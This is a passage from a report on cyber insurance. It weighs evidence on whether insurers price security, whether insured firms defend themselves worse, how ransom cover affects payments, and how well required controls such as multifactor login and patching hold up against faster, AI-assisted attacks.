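Researchers at RUSI and the University of Kent described the same problem in 2021. Insurers had spent two decades competing to establish a new product, and most had used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to improve their customers' defences. The researchers also found that insurers struggled to collect and share reliable data, and so could not judge a firm's security practices well enough to price them. Underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists in a focus group for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) had also pointed to gaps at several stages of data gathering. That project outlined a data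 set that competing insurers could share.

Insurers have another reason to be lenient. *Insurance and enterprise*, an article based on interviews with industry insiders, argues that strict underwriting gets in the way of the insurer's business as well as the customer's. An insurer can avoid that conflict by reducing losses after an attack, which customers do not resent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage firms to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one. The emergency line that helped the payroll bureau, for example, can shorten an outage considerably but does not close the opening the criminals used.

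The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh draws a harsher conclusion in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), calling insurers "symbolic regulators". He argues that their questionnaires, scans and advice look like supervision but do little to make customers more secure. His earlier research drew on industry conferences, webinars and marketing documents, which are better evidence of how insurers present their services than of what happens inside the firms that buy them. Ning's finding that insurers screen on weakly informative answers gives his argument separate support. "Symbolic" fits less well where insurers refuse cover, since the airport that Allianz turned down had to improve its security, find a less demanding insurer or go without.

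### Checking after the loss

Insurers who do not verify a firm's answers before selling the policy can still check them when the firm makes a claim. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that insurers were examining claims more closely as rates declined. Disputes were often about whether the policyholder had enforced its security measures, particularly multifactor login, at the time of the breach. Gavin Mead of the consultancy PwC said that policyholders were recovering a smaller share of their costs.

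The threat of such checks can keep applicants honest. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models a firm that can exaggerate its security to get a discount and an insurer that can audit it after a claim. Suppose that the payroll bureau has no monitoring service but reports one to get the USD 1,200 discount. Each year it has a 1-in-100 chance of a break-in for which the insurer would owe USD 240,000. If the insurer audited every claim and refused to pay when it found a false answer, the lie would cost the bureau an average of USD 2,400 a year, twice what it gained. If the insurer audited fewer than half of all claims, the bureau would gain on average by lying.

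With audits, though, a firm can lose its payout for an honest mistake as well as for a lie. The office manager who ticked the box for multifactor login in good faith would learn what the question meant only after the break-in. A check before the sale would have given the bureau time to fix the server.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers can fairly object that Ning's data stop in 2022, just as underwriting was becoming stricter. Sezaneh Seymour and Daniel Woods of Coalition, writing in Pain and Romanosky's report, say insurers no longer wait for the annual renewal. Coalition runs decoy systems that attract criminals, warns customers about flaws under active attack and helps them with repairs. Customers who use such services may get a lower retention. At-Bay, Beazley and Coalition have set up teams that monitor customers' networks for a fee. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re work with Google Cloud,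 whose customers can send insurers up-to-date reports on their security settings. These reports show which controls are switched on, which an outside scan cannot show.

Better prediction also looks feasible. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2025 study in which machine-learning models were on average 18% better than insurers' historical ratings at telling high-risk small firms from low-risk ones, and cut assessment time from two weeks to under a day. This result does not show whether any insurer changed its prices.

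Seymour and Woods concede that most insurers still depend on outside scans, or on questionnaires and uploaded documents, which are often incomplete. Customers may also hold back information for fear of higher premiums. Adam Abresch of the broker Acrisure told Cybersecurity Dive that firms with good detection tools can get cover, but do not always get better prices, deductibles or terms. As a broker, Abresch has an interest in cheaper policies for his clients, but his complaint matches what Ning found in the earlier contracts.

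Insurers will not quickly learn from experience how to price cyber risk. In *Demystifying Adverse Selection in Cyber Insurance*, the insurer At-Bay acknowledges that the industry has limited experience of pricing cyber risk profitably. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) expects a robust record of claims to take decades to build. By then, many of the early claims will describe attacks no longer in use, and if attackers' methods changed faster, the data would go out of date even sooner.

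Insurers could settle much of the argument by publishing data they already hold on loss ratios (claims paid divided by premiums earned) for customers with good and poor security. The careful bureau has expected claims of USD 2,400 a year, and the riskier one USD 7,200. If an insurer charged both USD 5,800, the average plus USD 1,000 for its own costs, it would pay out 41% of the careful bureau's premium in claims and 124% of the riskier one's. If it priced each bureau separately, adding the same USD 1,000, the loss ratios would be 71% and 88%. A wide gap in loss ratios between well-defended and poorly defended customers would mean that insurers still fail to price the differences in security they can see.

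Renewal prices offer a second test. If monitoring during the policy now affects prices, a firm that improves its security should pay less the following year than a similar firm that does not, after adjusting for market-wide price changes. Repeating Ning's analysis on contracts sold since 2023 would show whether this happens.

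## Whether firms defend themselves better once insured

Insurance can improve security even when premiums reflect it poorly, if firms strengthen their defences to get a policy and maintain them afterwards. It can also weaken security if firms let their defences slip once covered, a form of moral hazard, but the better studies have found no sign of this. The evidence that insured firms improve their defences is weaker and comes mostly from surveys by companies with a commercial interest.

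### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 1,000 firms bought cyber insurance and 1,000 others did not. In the year before the purchase, 60 of the buyers and 30 of the others suffered a serious incident. In the year after, 45 of the buyers and 35 of the others did. Someone who looked only at the second year would conclude that insurance makes firms careless, because the buyers had more incidents, while someone who followed only the buyers would conclude that insurance cut incidents by a quarter.

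Neither conclusion takes into account why firms bought insurance. Ning found that firms tend to apply after an incident or a fall in their security score. Buyers are therefore already riskier than other firms when they apply, and some have just had an unusually bad year that probably would not have been repeated even without insurance.

A fairer test compares firms that bought insurance with firms that did not, but whose incidents had followed the same trend for several years beforehand. If the buyers then do better or worse than the non-buyers, insurance is a more plausible cause, though not a certain one. For example, a new head of security might buy a policy and, in the same month, better software that they would have bought anyway.

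### What happened to firms after they bought cover

The best evidence is in Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a short account of an event study that the insurance broker ran with the University of St. Gallen. Marsh lined firms up by the date they bought cyber insurance and tracked ransomware attacks in the years before and after. It used over a decade of its records of policies and incidents for clients with revenue under USD 1 billion. It grouped firms with similar earlier trends in risk and adjusted for year, revenue, headcount, industry and location. Buyers and non-buyers had the same rate of ransomware attacks before the purchase, and Marsh found no statistically significant rise among buyers afterwards.

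Marsh concludes that buying insurance "does not increase ransomware risk", which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of an increase. Marsh gives no sample size, and a study needs many firms to detect a change because ransomware attacks are rare. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 0.6% of medium-sized Dutch companies and 1.3% of large ones suffer an attack each year. If insurance doubled a 0.6% risk, a study would need to follow about 3,900 buyers and as many non-buyers for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level.

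Marsh's incident data probably make buyers of cyber insurance look worse than they are, because a client with a cyber policy has a good reason to tell its broker about an attack, while a client without one may never mention it. If buyers' reported attacks did not rise despite this bias, widespread carelessness seems unlikely, though the bias could also hide a real improvement. Marsh also assumed that each client used only one broker, so it would count a client that bought its cyber policy elsewhere as uninsured.

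Marsh was testing whether criminals single out insured firms, and a count of attacks cannot fully separate that from the quality of the firms' defences, because better defences and more determined attackers could offset each other. But if the conditions of cover had greatly strengthened firms against ransomware, buyers should have suffered fewer attacks than the firms they were matched with. Marsh reports no such fall, though as a broker it would have had good reason to advertise one.

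Ning's study of broker contracts, summarised for Pain and Romanosky, looked more directly at defences. It found no evidence that buying cover raised a firm's cyber risk, measured by either its outside security score or its likelihood of an incident. Unlike Marsh's data, the score can reveal unpatched systems at a firm that nobody has attacked yet, though it can't reveal neglected backups.

These two results support each other less than independent studies would, because both come from St. Gallen and draw on the clients of large brokers. Ning's data also cover the years when insurers were imposing stricter conditions, which may have offset any temptation for firms to relax their defences. Competition has since made such conditions harder to enforce, so firms buying cover in 2026 may behave differently.

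### A study that links insurance with more breaches

Oyima-Antseleve reached the opposite conclusion using data from October 2022 to October 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American firms. The insured companies were more prone to attack, and Oyima-Antseleve argues that they used insurance as a substitute for defence. The security scores came from SecurityScorecard, which grades firms from A to F on matters such as how fast they install patches.

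The main result comes from a logit regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an event. The regression uses 547 observations and adjusts for industry and quarter. On Oyima-Antseleve's conference poster, the coefficient for insurance is 0.961, with a standard error of 0.474. Insured firms therefore had about 2.6 times the odds of a breach. The 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to 6.6, so the data are compatible with either a modest difference or a very large one.

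The regression also does little to separate the effect of insurance from firms' reasons for buying it. Unlike Marsh's analysis, it does not match firms on their earlier trends, and one year of data leaves little room to do so. The security score should account for differences in risk between firms, but it had no detectable relationship with breaches in this regression. SecurityScorecard, by contrast, finds that F-rated companies are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as A-rated ones. Oyima-Antseleve also describes self-selection, in which the firms that buy insurance are more alert to their own risk. Insured firms raised their cash reserves as a breach became more likely, while uninsured firms did not. If companies buy insurance because they expect a breach, the same link between insurance and breaches would appear even if insurance did not make them more careless.

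The study does show why large companies might not worry much about breaches. Target's 2013 data breach cost the retailer USD 252 million before insurance paid USD 90 million and tax deductions saved USD 57 million. The remaining USD 105 million was close to 0.1% of the company's 2014 sales. Insurance weakened Target's incentive to prevent such a breach, but that incentive was already small for a company of its size.

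### What firms tell surveys

Surveys give a far more encouraging picture. Four of them asked firms about their own spending or precautions:

| Who ran the survey | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Sophos, a security company (2024) | 76% increased their security investment in order to apply for cover |
| Delinea, a security company | About 96% bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them |
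| At-Bay, an insurer, which commissioned its survey | Over 70% called cyber cover important or critical and reported higher security spending over 12 months |
| The University of California, Berkeley (2025), on health care | 80% added controls, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce premiums |

Pain and Romanosky cite the first three as signs that underwriting improves security. Sophos and Delinea sell the kind of products that insurers ask for, and At-Bay sells both insurance and security services, so each gains if firms believe that insurance and security spending go together. The figure from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is the most useful of the four because the centre has no product to sell. According to FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool*, the centre also found that small health-care organisations pay about USD 818 in premiums per hospital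 bed, compared with USD 369 to 645 for larger ones.

The surveys are reasonable evidence that insurers' demands lead firms to spend money on security, but poor evidence that firms lose less as a result, because none of them compares the respondents' losses with those of similar uninsured firms. Security spending also rises for other reasons, including fear, new regulations and a breach at a competitor. A firm that had already planned to buy intrusion-detection software may say it did so for the insurer because it timed the order to the policy's renewal date.

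A firm that buys a security product may also fail to keep using it properly. Suppose the payroll bureau installs detection software in March to get its policy in April. The software protects the bureau only if it runs on every machine and somebody reads the alerts. By December an employee may have switched it off on the server because it slowed down the payroll run, but the bureau would still truthfully say in a survey that it had invested in security to qualify.

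Claims data suggest that such gaps are common among firms that suffer losses. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, repeats a figure from a 2025 conference that 45% of new cyber claims in the first half of that year involved attackers getting in through a virtual private network without multifactor login. Some of those firms may have told their insurer that they had multifactor login, and others may have found an insurer that did not ask. The share of all insured firms without it is probably lower than 45%, since those firms should be more likely to make claims.

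Insurers could replace the surveys with much better evidence. A researcher at the American think tank RAND told Insurance Times that insurers could match what firms put on their applications with the claims those firms later make. The comparison would show which promised controls came with lower losses, and how much lower.

### Less prevention, more response

Insurance can weaken a firm's efforts before an attack and strengthen them afterwards. Hui and colleagues show how with a two-stage model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*. The firm first decides how much to invest in prevention, which lowers the chance of a breach with diminishing returns. If a breach happens, it learns how large the loss could be and decides how much to spend on limiting it, for example by hiring investigators, lawyers and recovery specialists.

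An uninsured firm keeps spending on its response until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of losses. An insured firm calculates differently. Suppose its policy pays 80% of its response costs, and also 80% of its losses, but only for half of the kinds of loss that a breach causes. Damage to its reputation, say, is not covered. A further USD 100 of response then costs the firm USD 20. Each dollar of loss that the response prevents saves the firm 60 cents on average, since the insurer would have paid the other 40. The firm therefore gains if the USD 100 prevents more than about USD 33 of losses. In general it keeps going until the last dollar of response prevents this much loss:

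(1 − d) / (1 − b × d)

Here d is the share of covered costs that the insurer pays, and b is the share of losses that the policy covers. If the policy covered every kind of loss (b = 1), the fraction would equal 1, and the firm would spend the same amount as it would without insurance. Insurance increases spending on response because it covers response costs more fully than losses.

Spending USD 100 to save USD 33 looks wasteful for the firm and its insurer combined, but it may still be worthwhile for society as a whole because a quick response also protects people outside the contract. For example, the payroll bureau's clients gain if investigators find the stolen records in two days instead of two months.

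Prevention is subject to the same moral hazard as the bureau's monitoring service, and Hui and colleagues find that insurance reduces prevention in most cases. With the right combination of coverage and cost-sharing, though, the better response more than offsets the weaker prevention, so the expected loss after response falls. If prevention drops too far, breaches become so frequent that total losses rise.

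Hui and colleagues assume in their model that the price of a policy does not depend on the firm's prevention, and they leave out rewards for good behaviour because these are uncommon in cyber insurance. They cite earlier theoretical work in which insurance can go along with more prevention if the insurer can write prevention into the contract. Such contract terms may be why Marsh and Ning found no deterioration. The terms could be raising prevention about as much as the promise of a payout reduces it, although neither study can show this.

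Faster attacks make the trade less attractive because responders have less chance to limit the damage when an automated intrusion goes from entry to destroyed data in minutes. They can still restore systems, notify clients and deal with regulators.

### Whether insurance raises ransoms

Ransom payments affect more than the firm that pays, because they finance further attacks. Critics say insurers encourage firms to pay. In 2021, after French officials raised this concern, the French insurer AXA announced that it would stop writing new policies in France that cover ransoms. In 2024, a senior American security official called for an end to such cover.

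In theory the effect can go either way. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models a bargain between a hacked firm and its attacker. The policy pays one amount if the firm pays the ransom and another if the firm refuses and suffers the disruption. The firm accepts any demand that leaves it no worse off than refusing, so the highest ransom it will pay is:

harm from refusing + cover for the ransom − cover for the harm

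Suppose refusing would cost the payroll bureau USD 250,000. Its highest acceptable ransom then depends on its policy:

| Policy | Cover if it pays | Cover if it refuses | Highest ransom it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | USD 250,000 |
| Disruption only | 0 | USD 240,000 | USD 10,000 |
| Both equally | USD 240,000 | USD 240,000 | USD 250,000 |
| Ransom only | USD 240,000 | 0 | USD 490,000 |

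Insurance against disruption strengthens the bureau's bargaining position, because the bureau is better able to refuse the attacker's demand. An attacker that could sell the stolen data for USD 30,000 would not settle for USD 10,000, and the bureau would pay nothing.

The results depend on whether attackers can read the policy, which some try to find by searching the victim's files. If they can, Perdikakis finds that insurers will fully cover disruption, which pushes ransoms down to what the attackers could earn from the data. If they cannot, they must guess, and generous ransom cover and high demands can sustain each other. The firm's cash then matters, because an uninsured bureau with only USD 100,000 in the bank cannot pay more than that, whatever refusal would cost it, while a policy that covers both outcomes equally lets it pay up to USD 250,000. In such cases insurance can leave firms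 worse off and attackers better off, and Perdikakis shows that a legal cap on ransom cover can restore firms' bargaining advantage.

The model leaves out any effect of insurance on how much care firms take, and assumes that insured and uninsured firms are equally likely to suffer a successful attack. Marsh's results make the second assumption reasonable. The basic model also has only one insurer, which affects how much of the gain firms keep more than it affects the bargaining.

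*Ransomware Economics* (2023), by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, partially tests the theory by combining Dutch police reports with the files of a company that helps victims recover. In the 382 cases where the victim's insurance status was known, 44% of the 75 insured victims paid the ransom, compared with 24% of the 307 uninsured ones. Among those who paid, the average payment was €708,000 for insured victims and €133,000 for uninsured ones.

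Because the insured firms differed in other ways, the researchers adjusted for revenue, backups, data theft, year and whether the case came from the recovery company's files. They estimated one equation for whether a victim paid and another for how much. After these adjustments, insurance had no significant effect on whether victims paid, but insured victims who did pay paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 4.9 times.

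The first of these findings needs careful interpretation. In the recovery company's files, 52% of victims paid, compared with 21% of those who went only to the police, and insurers routinely connect their customers with such companies. If insurance brings in specialists and their involvement makes payment more likely, adjusting for the specialists removes part of the effect of insurance. But the specialists may not be the reason for the higher payment rate, since victims in the worst trouble are the most likely to seek expert help and would have paid more often even without it.

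In 2025, Meurs and colleagues reanalysed the same records, splitting the negotiation into stages from the attacker's first offer to talk through to what happened after payment. They again found no evidence that insurance made payment more likely, but insured victims got smaller discounts. They suggest that insurance doesn't change the decision to pay because it covers both the ransom and the income lost by refusing, which fits the "both equally" row in the table. Insured victims may pay more because attackers expect them to have money, or because firms that depend heavily on their computers have more to lose and are more likely to buy insurance.

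The cases date from 2019 to 2022 and are mostly Dutch, and only one researcher could see the confidential files, so nobody else can readily check the coding. Ransoms have also grown. At one negotiating firm that Meurs and colleagues cite, the average payment rose from about USD 6,000 in late 2018 to USD 1.13 million in mid-2025. Even so, the best available field data and the theory support the same remedy. Meurs and colleagues recommend that insurers offer higher limits for disruption than for ransoms, or make the victim bear part of any ransom. Either would make refusing cheaper relative to paying, while leaving a desperate firm free to pay. A complete ban on ransom cover would be harsher and, according to the 2023 study, might achieve little if the rest of the payout gave the firm enough cash to pay anyway.

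### Prevention services that few firms may use

Insurers can also improve security more directly than through prices or conditions, by doing some of the work themselves. Pain and Romanosky describe warnings that insurers sent in March 2024 about a flaw in Citrix software, with advice on installing the patch. Their report also includes success stories that the insurer Resilience chose. In one, a veterinary medicine company with weak internal controls could get only limited cover. The insurer helped it rank the missing controls, and the company then put the critical ones in place.

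Such examples show what the services can do for a willing customer, but many customers never use them. In a survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, 32.5% of respondents did not know whether their cyber policy included any free risk-management services. Even customers who know about a free scan may not use it or act on its results.

Firms hold back for sensible reasons as well as careless ones. Some fear higher premiums if the insurer learns of their weaknesses, and some suspect that the insurer's partner companies are selling them things they do not need. Others dislike changes that interrupt daily work, especially if the insurer wants to keep checking afterwards. In one poll, 49% of British insurance brokers had met resistance from a client's IT department, which said the firm did not need cyber insurance.

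A more basic obstacle for small firms is having nobody to act on a warning. The paid monitoring that some insurers now offer would suit a firm like the payroll bureau better than another email about a software flaw. Pain and Romanosky note that sales of such services alongside insurance remain limited in some markets, and that inconsistent regulation and worries about conflicts of interest may have slowed them in the United States.

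## Whether the required security controls work against automated attacks

An insurer that requires security controls reduces losses only if those controls work. Multifactor login clearly protects individual accounts, and firms that patch quickly and monitor their devices make fewer claims. But nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that people ran by hand. Some policies also give firms far more time to patch than attackers now need to exploit a flaw.

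### How the controls interrupt an attack

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, lists 12 controls that insurers treat as minimum requirements. Five of these controls act at different points in an attack on the payroll bureau.

Suppose criminals have bought a clerk's password. Multifactor login stops them, because they also need a code or an approval from the clerk's phone. They could instead get in through a flaw in the bureau's remote-access device, unless the bureau has patched it. Endpoint detection and response software on each computer looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program collecting passwords, and can block it. If the criminals still lock the files, the bureau can restore them from an offline copy. A rehearsed incident plan saves time throughout, because staff already know who may shut down the server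 and how to pay wages without it.

### What claims data show

Marsh McLennan matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = chance of a claim without the control / chance of a claim with it

| Control | Signal strength | Implied fall in chance of a claim | Firms that have it |
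|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Advanced device monitoring | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws in 7 days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Target of patching critical flaws in 7 days | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |
| Multifactor login for remote access, administrators and critical data | 1.44 | 31% | – |

These ratios partly measure what sort of firm has the control. Only 4% of firms lacked automatic enforcement of settings, so its ratio, the highest, depends on a small and probably neglectful group. The target for fixing high-severity flaws is more strongly linked to fewer claims than the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. This may be because only the most diligent firms fix less severe flaws quickly. Firms that required multifactor login for administrators were slightly more likely to claim than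 firms that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious.

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academics. Reducing the attack surface (the systems and settings an attacker can reach) and patching quickly consistently ranked first and second, and this agreement gives more confidence in the results. One insurer found that customers with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. But few of the studies could test cause and effect, and researchers mostly examined what a scan can detect from outside.

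The review also warns about confounding. In data from the security firms Arete and Cyentia, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without, although a login code does not restore locked files. Well-run firms are probably more likely to have multifactor login and also recover more easily. In the same data, having backups made no significant difference to whether a victim paid, but 65% of victims who were able to recover paid, compared with 84% of those who were not. An insurer would therefore learn more by asking when a firm last restored its files than by asking whether it has backups.

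Rehearsed incident response plans have a weaker measured link with claims. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that hold regular drills are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. A plan cannot keep intruders out, so either trained staff stop some intrusions before they become claims or, as Marsh McLennan suggests, drills lead firms to strengthen other controls. The same research links each additional 25% of computers under device monitoring with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of organisations and that monitoring software performed better when it blocked threats automatically.

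### Why multifactor login protects accounts better than firms

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login system between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled the results up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

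The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells multifactor login, and careful organisations may be more likely to switch it on. A smaller test provides stronger evidence. Attackers tried leaked passwords on 7,861 accounts protected by multifactor login, which stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with about 1% for an authentication app.

The fall is 99% per account but only 31% per firm, partly because one unprotected account can let an attacker in. At Microsoft's rates, and if each account's risk were independent, the bureau's 30 accounts would have a 26% chance of at least one takeover over those five months without multifactor login, and a 0.24% chance with it on every account. If only the contractor's account lacked it, the chance would be 1.2%, five times as high. Real attackers also look for unprotected accounts. Chuck Norton, an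 adviser at Resilience, says few clients know what percentage of their privileged accounts have multifactor login.

Exceptions cannot explain the whole gap, because 1.2% is still far below 26%. Many claims start with something a login check does not affect, such as an unpatched device, a supplier failure or a clerk who sends money to a fraudster.

### Is the evidence too thin?

FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the US Treasury, says that controls with empirical backing "remain few and far between". The claim supports FDD's own proposal of public reinsurance for insurers that share their data. It understates the evidence for multifactor login, but is fair for backups and incident plans, which are supported only by a few correlations.

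The best result for a package of controls comes from a study, cited by Woods and Seymour, of firms in Israel. Among firms with six basic measures, including two-factor login, prompt updates and device monitoring, 42% reported an attack in the previous year, compared with 80% of other firms. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, and a firm with poor monitoring may not notice every attack.

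There is better evidence on what firms buy after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki et al., 2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five functions (identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering) each organisation's security products covered. Between 2018 and 2022 the average rose from 1.54 to 2.42 among attacked organisations, and from 1.51 to 1.93 among the rest. The estimated effect of an attack is the difference between these increases, about 0.47 of a function, and is statistically significant. Attacked organisations also moved towards large vendors.

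The study measures adoption, so it cannot show whether the new products prevented a second attack. With only one observation from before the attacks, it also cannot show whether adoption was already changing differently in the two groups. In 2018, future victims owned an average of 2.43 security products and the other organisations 2.46, so an insurer could not have used the number of products to predict which organisations criminals would attack. This fits Woods and Seymour's view that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Their conclusion that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk seems too strong, because an insurer can require multifactor login on every account and verify it rather than rely on a ticked box.

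### Which controls weaken when attackers use AI

None of these studies isolated attacks run by AI agents, so any judgement about AI has to start from how each control works. Google's 2019 study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Criminals had reason to save targeted attacks for valuable victims, because each one took a person's time. If AI let them target everyone this way, the share of phishing attacks getting through would rise from 4% to 24% without any new technique. Phishing-resistant login, which does not work on a fake website, should hold up better. Marsh McLennan links it with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than ordinary multifactor login.

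Device monitoring should keep most of its value if it blocks threats automatically, since intruders now often move too fast for a person to read each alert first. At one of Resilience's clients, an architecture firm, a caller posing as the security team persuaded an employee to install a remote-access tool. The attackers controlled an administrator's account within hours, but the monitoring software stopped them when they had reached only part of the firm's systems. The firm restored its files and refused to pay the ransom.

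Backups do not protect against data theft. Theft without encryption made up 58% of Resilience's ransomware cases in 2025 and 46% in the first half of 2026. Attackers still encrypted files in more than half of the 2026 cases, so backups remain useful, though seldom sufficient. None of the five controls helps much against a payment request made with a cloned voice.

Hardening probably weakens least, because an agent cannot enter through a service that the firm has switched off.

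### Thirty days to patch, two days to attack

Some insurers make patching a condition of payment. *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (DiSabatino, 2025) describes clauses under which insurers deny a claim if the firm has left a flaw with a severity score of 8 out of 10 unpatched for more than 30 days. Tiago Henriques of Coalition told DiSabatino that British and Canadian insurers commonly used such clauses when cover was scarce, and that some still do.

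Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw two days after its patch is released. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that Verizon found in 2026 an average patching time of 43 days. A firm that took that long would be exposed for 41 days. A clause requiring it to patch by day 30 would cut the exposure to 28 days, a 32% reduction. If exploitation began after one day, the reduction would be 31%. When attackers took 63 days on average to begin exploiting a flaw, the same deadline left about a month to spare.

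Even 32% flatters the rule, because a firm needs to suffer only one break-in. If attackers have a chance q of breaking in on each exposed day, their chance over n days is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Firm patches on | Exposed days | Chance of break-in, q = 1% | Chance of break-in, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 43 (no rule) | 41 | 34% | 99% |
| Day 30 | 28 | 25% | 95% |
| Day 7 | 5 | 5% | 41% |
| Day 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

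Against slow attackers, the 30-day rule cuts the risk from this flaw by about a quarter. Against attackers who scan the internet automatically and find most exposed systems within weeks, it cuts the risk by only 4%, while a seven-day rule cuts it by more than half. No patching deadline helps with flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, so a firm also needs hardening or separated networks.

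Insurers cannot simply require firms to install every patch within two days. In Verizon's 2026 data, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and the average time to fix them rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's researchers blame this backlog more than AI for the rise in exploitation so far, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Most of the patching is also unnecessary, because attackers only ever exploit 1% to 2% of flaws by Henriques's estimate, or about 5% by one that Woods and Seymour cite. The US government publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A two-day deadline for listed flaws in internet-facing systems would be stricter than a 30-day deadline for all flaws and take less work to meet, but it would still miss flaws that attackers exploit before anyone notices.

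### Recovery against prevention

In CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026), its head of threat intelligence, William Altman, argues that AI shortens the time between an attacker's entry and disruption, so recovery "may become" more important than preventative controls in determining the size of interruption losses. CyberCube sells risk analysis to insurers, and the announcement offers no data for this forecast.

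Claims data give it some support. The broker Willis analysed 5,500 claims from 2013 to 2026 and found that ransomware caused the most severe losses, mainly through lost productivity and long downtime, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). But Altman's claim concerns the size of a loss once an attack has succeeded, and a control that keeps attackers out mostly affects how often that happens. A firm dividing its budget needs to consider both:

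expected interruption loss = chance of attack × ½ × depth × duration

Halving the chance of a successful attack reduces expected lost income by as much as halving the length of the outage. For the payroll bureau, with a 1% annual risk and USD 60,000 of lost income, either saves USD 300 a year. Halving the chance also halves the expected cost of investigators, rebuilding and clients' claims, bringing the total saving from prevention to USD 1,250 a year. Recovery deserves the larger share of the budget where downtime makes up most of the loss, as it might at a factory, or where a firm has exhausted the cheap ways of keeping attackers out. A firm's own backups will not help much if a supplier's systems are down, and interruptions at suppliers caused 22% of Resilience's losses in 2024.

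### Warnings during the policy year

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that discounts for controls apply only when a firm buys or renews its policy. Alerts let an insurer influence the firm between renewals. After a serious flaw appeared in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Coalition telephoned affected customers. It found that attackers had already entered one customer's systems, and it removed their back door before they could steal data or deploy ransomware. Resilience warned a logistics company about a criminal campaign several days before the attackers arrived, and the company isolated the first machine they reached.

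Both insurers chose these stories themselves, and neither account compares the claims of customers who received alerts with those of similar customers who did not. In its *Q1 Ransomware Report*, the insurer Corvus reports that customers had an average head start of 15.5 days to patch before exploitation began, but this doesn't show whether they acted on the alerts. Customers can also count on that much time only if criminals need about two weeks to write working attack code, which is no longer a safe assumption. An early alert can still help if it tells the firm to disconnect a device that has no patch yet.

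The finding that firms with an unresolved critical flaw make 33% more claims allows a rough estimate of the benefit of alerts. If the flaw caused the whole difference, fixing it would cut a firm's chance of a claim by a quarter. If four in ten recipients acted on an alert, the average cut among recipients would be 10%. The cut would be smaller if firms that leave flaws open are also careless in other ways. An insurer could test this without withholding a warning from anyone, by choosing at random which customers get a telephone call as well as an email and comparing how quickly the two groups patch and how often they claim.

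## How AI-driven attacks could break insurers' loss models

Insurers can cope with more frequent attacks if they raise premiums quickly enough, as they did after a surge of ransomware between 2019 and 2021. A single event that hits thousands of customers is much harder to insure, because it could cost several years' premiums and nobody can measure how likely it is. AI could plausibly cause both more frequent attacks and an event on that scale. So far, US insurers' losses have risen only modestly relative to their premiums, and falling prices explain part of that rise.

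### How an insurer prices a year of claims

Chubb defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost of a claim. The standard pricing model multiplies them:

expected claims cost = number of customers × frequency × severity

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a USD 1 million claim. The insurer expects 100 claims costing USD 100 million. If it aims for a loss ratio of 60%, it charges each customer USD 16,667 and collects USD 167 million. The other 40% of premiums covers staff, brokers, reinsurance and profit.

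The model assumes that claims are largely independent, so that a claim by one customer does not make a claim by another more likely. The yearly number of claims then usually stays close to its average of 100. Its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and only one year in 200 brings more than about 126 claims. Even 126 claims would cost the insurer less than it collects in premiums.

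The model also assumes that the 1% rate, which the insurer takes from earlier claims, will hold until the policies end. Currat and colleagues explain that cyber risk undermines both assumptions, because firms share the same technology and attackers keep changing their methods.

### One portfolio, four sets of assumptions

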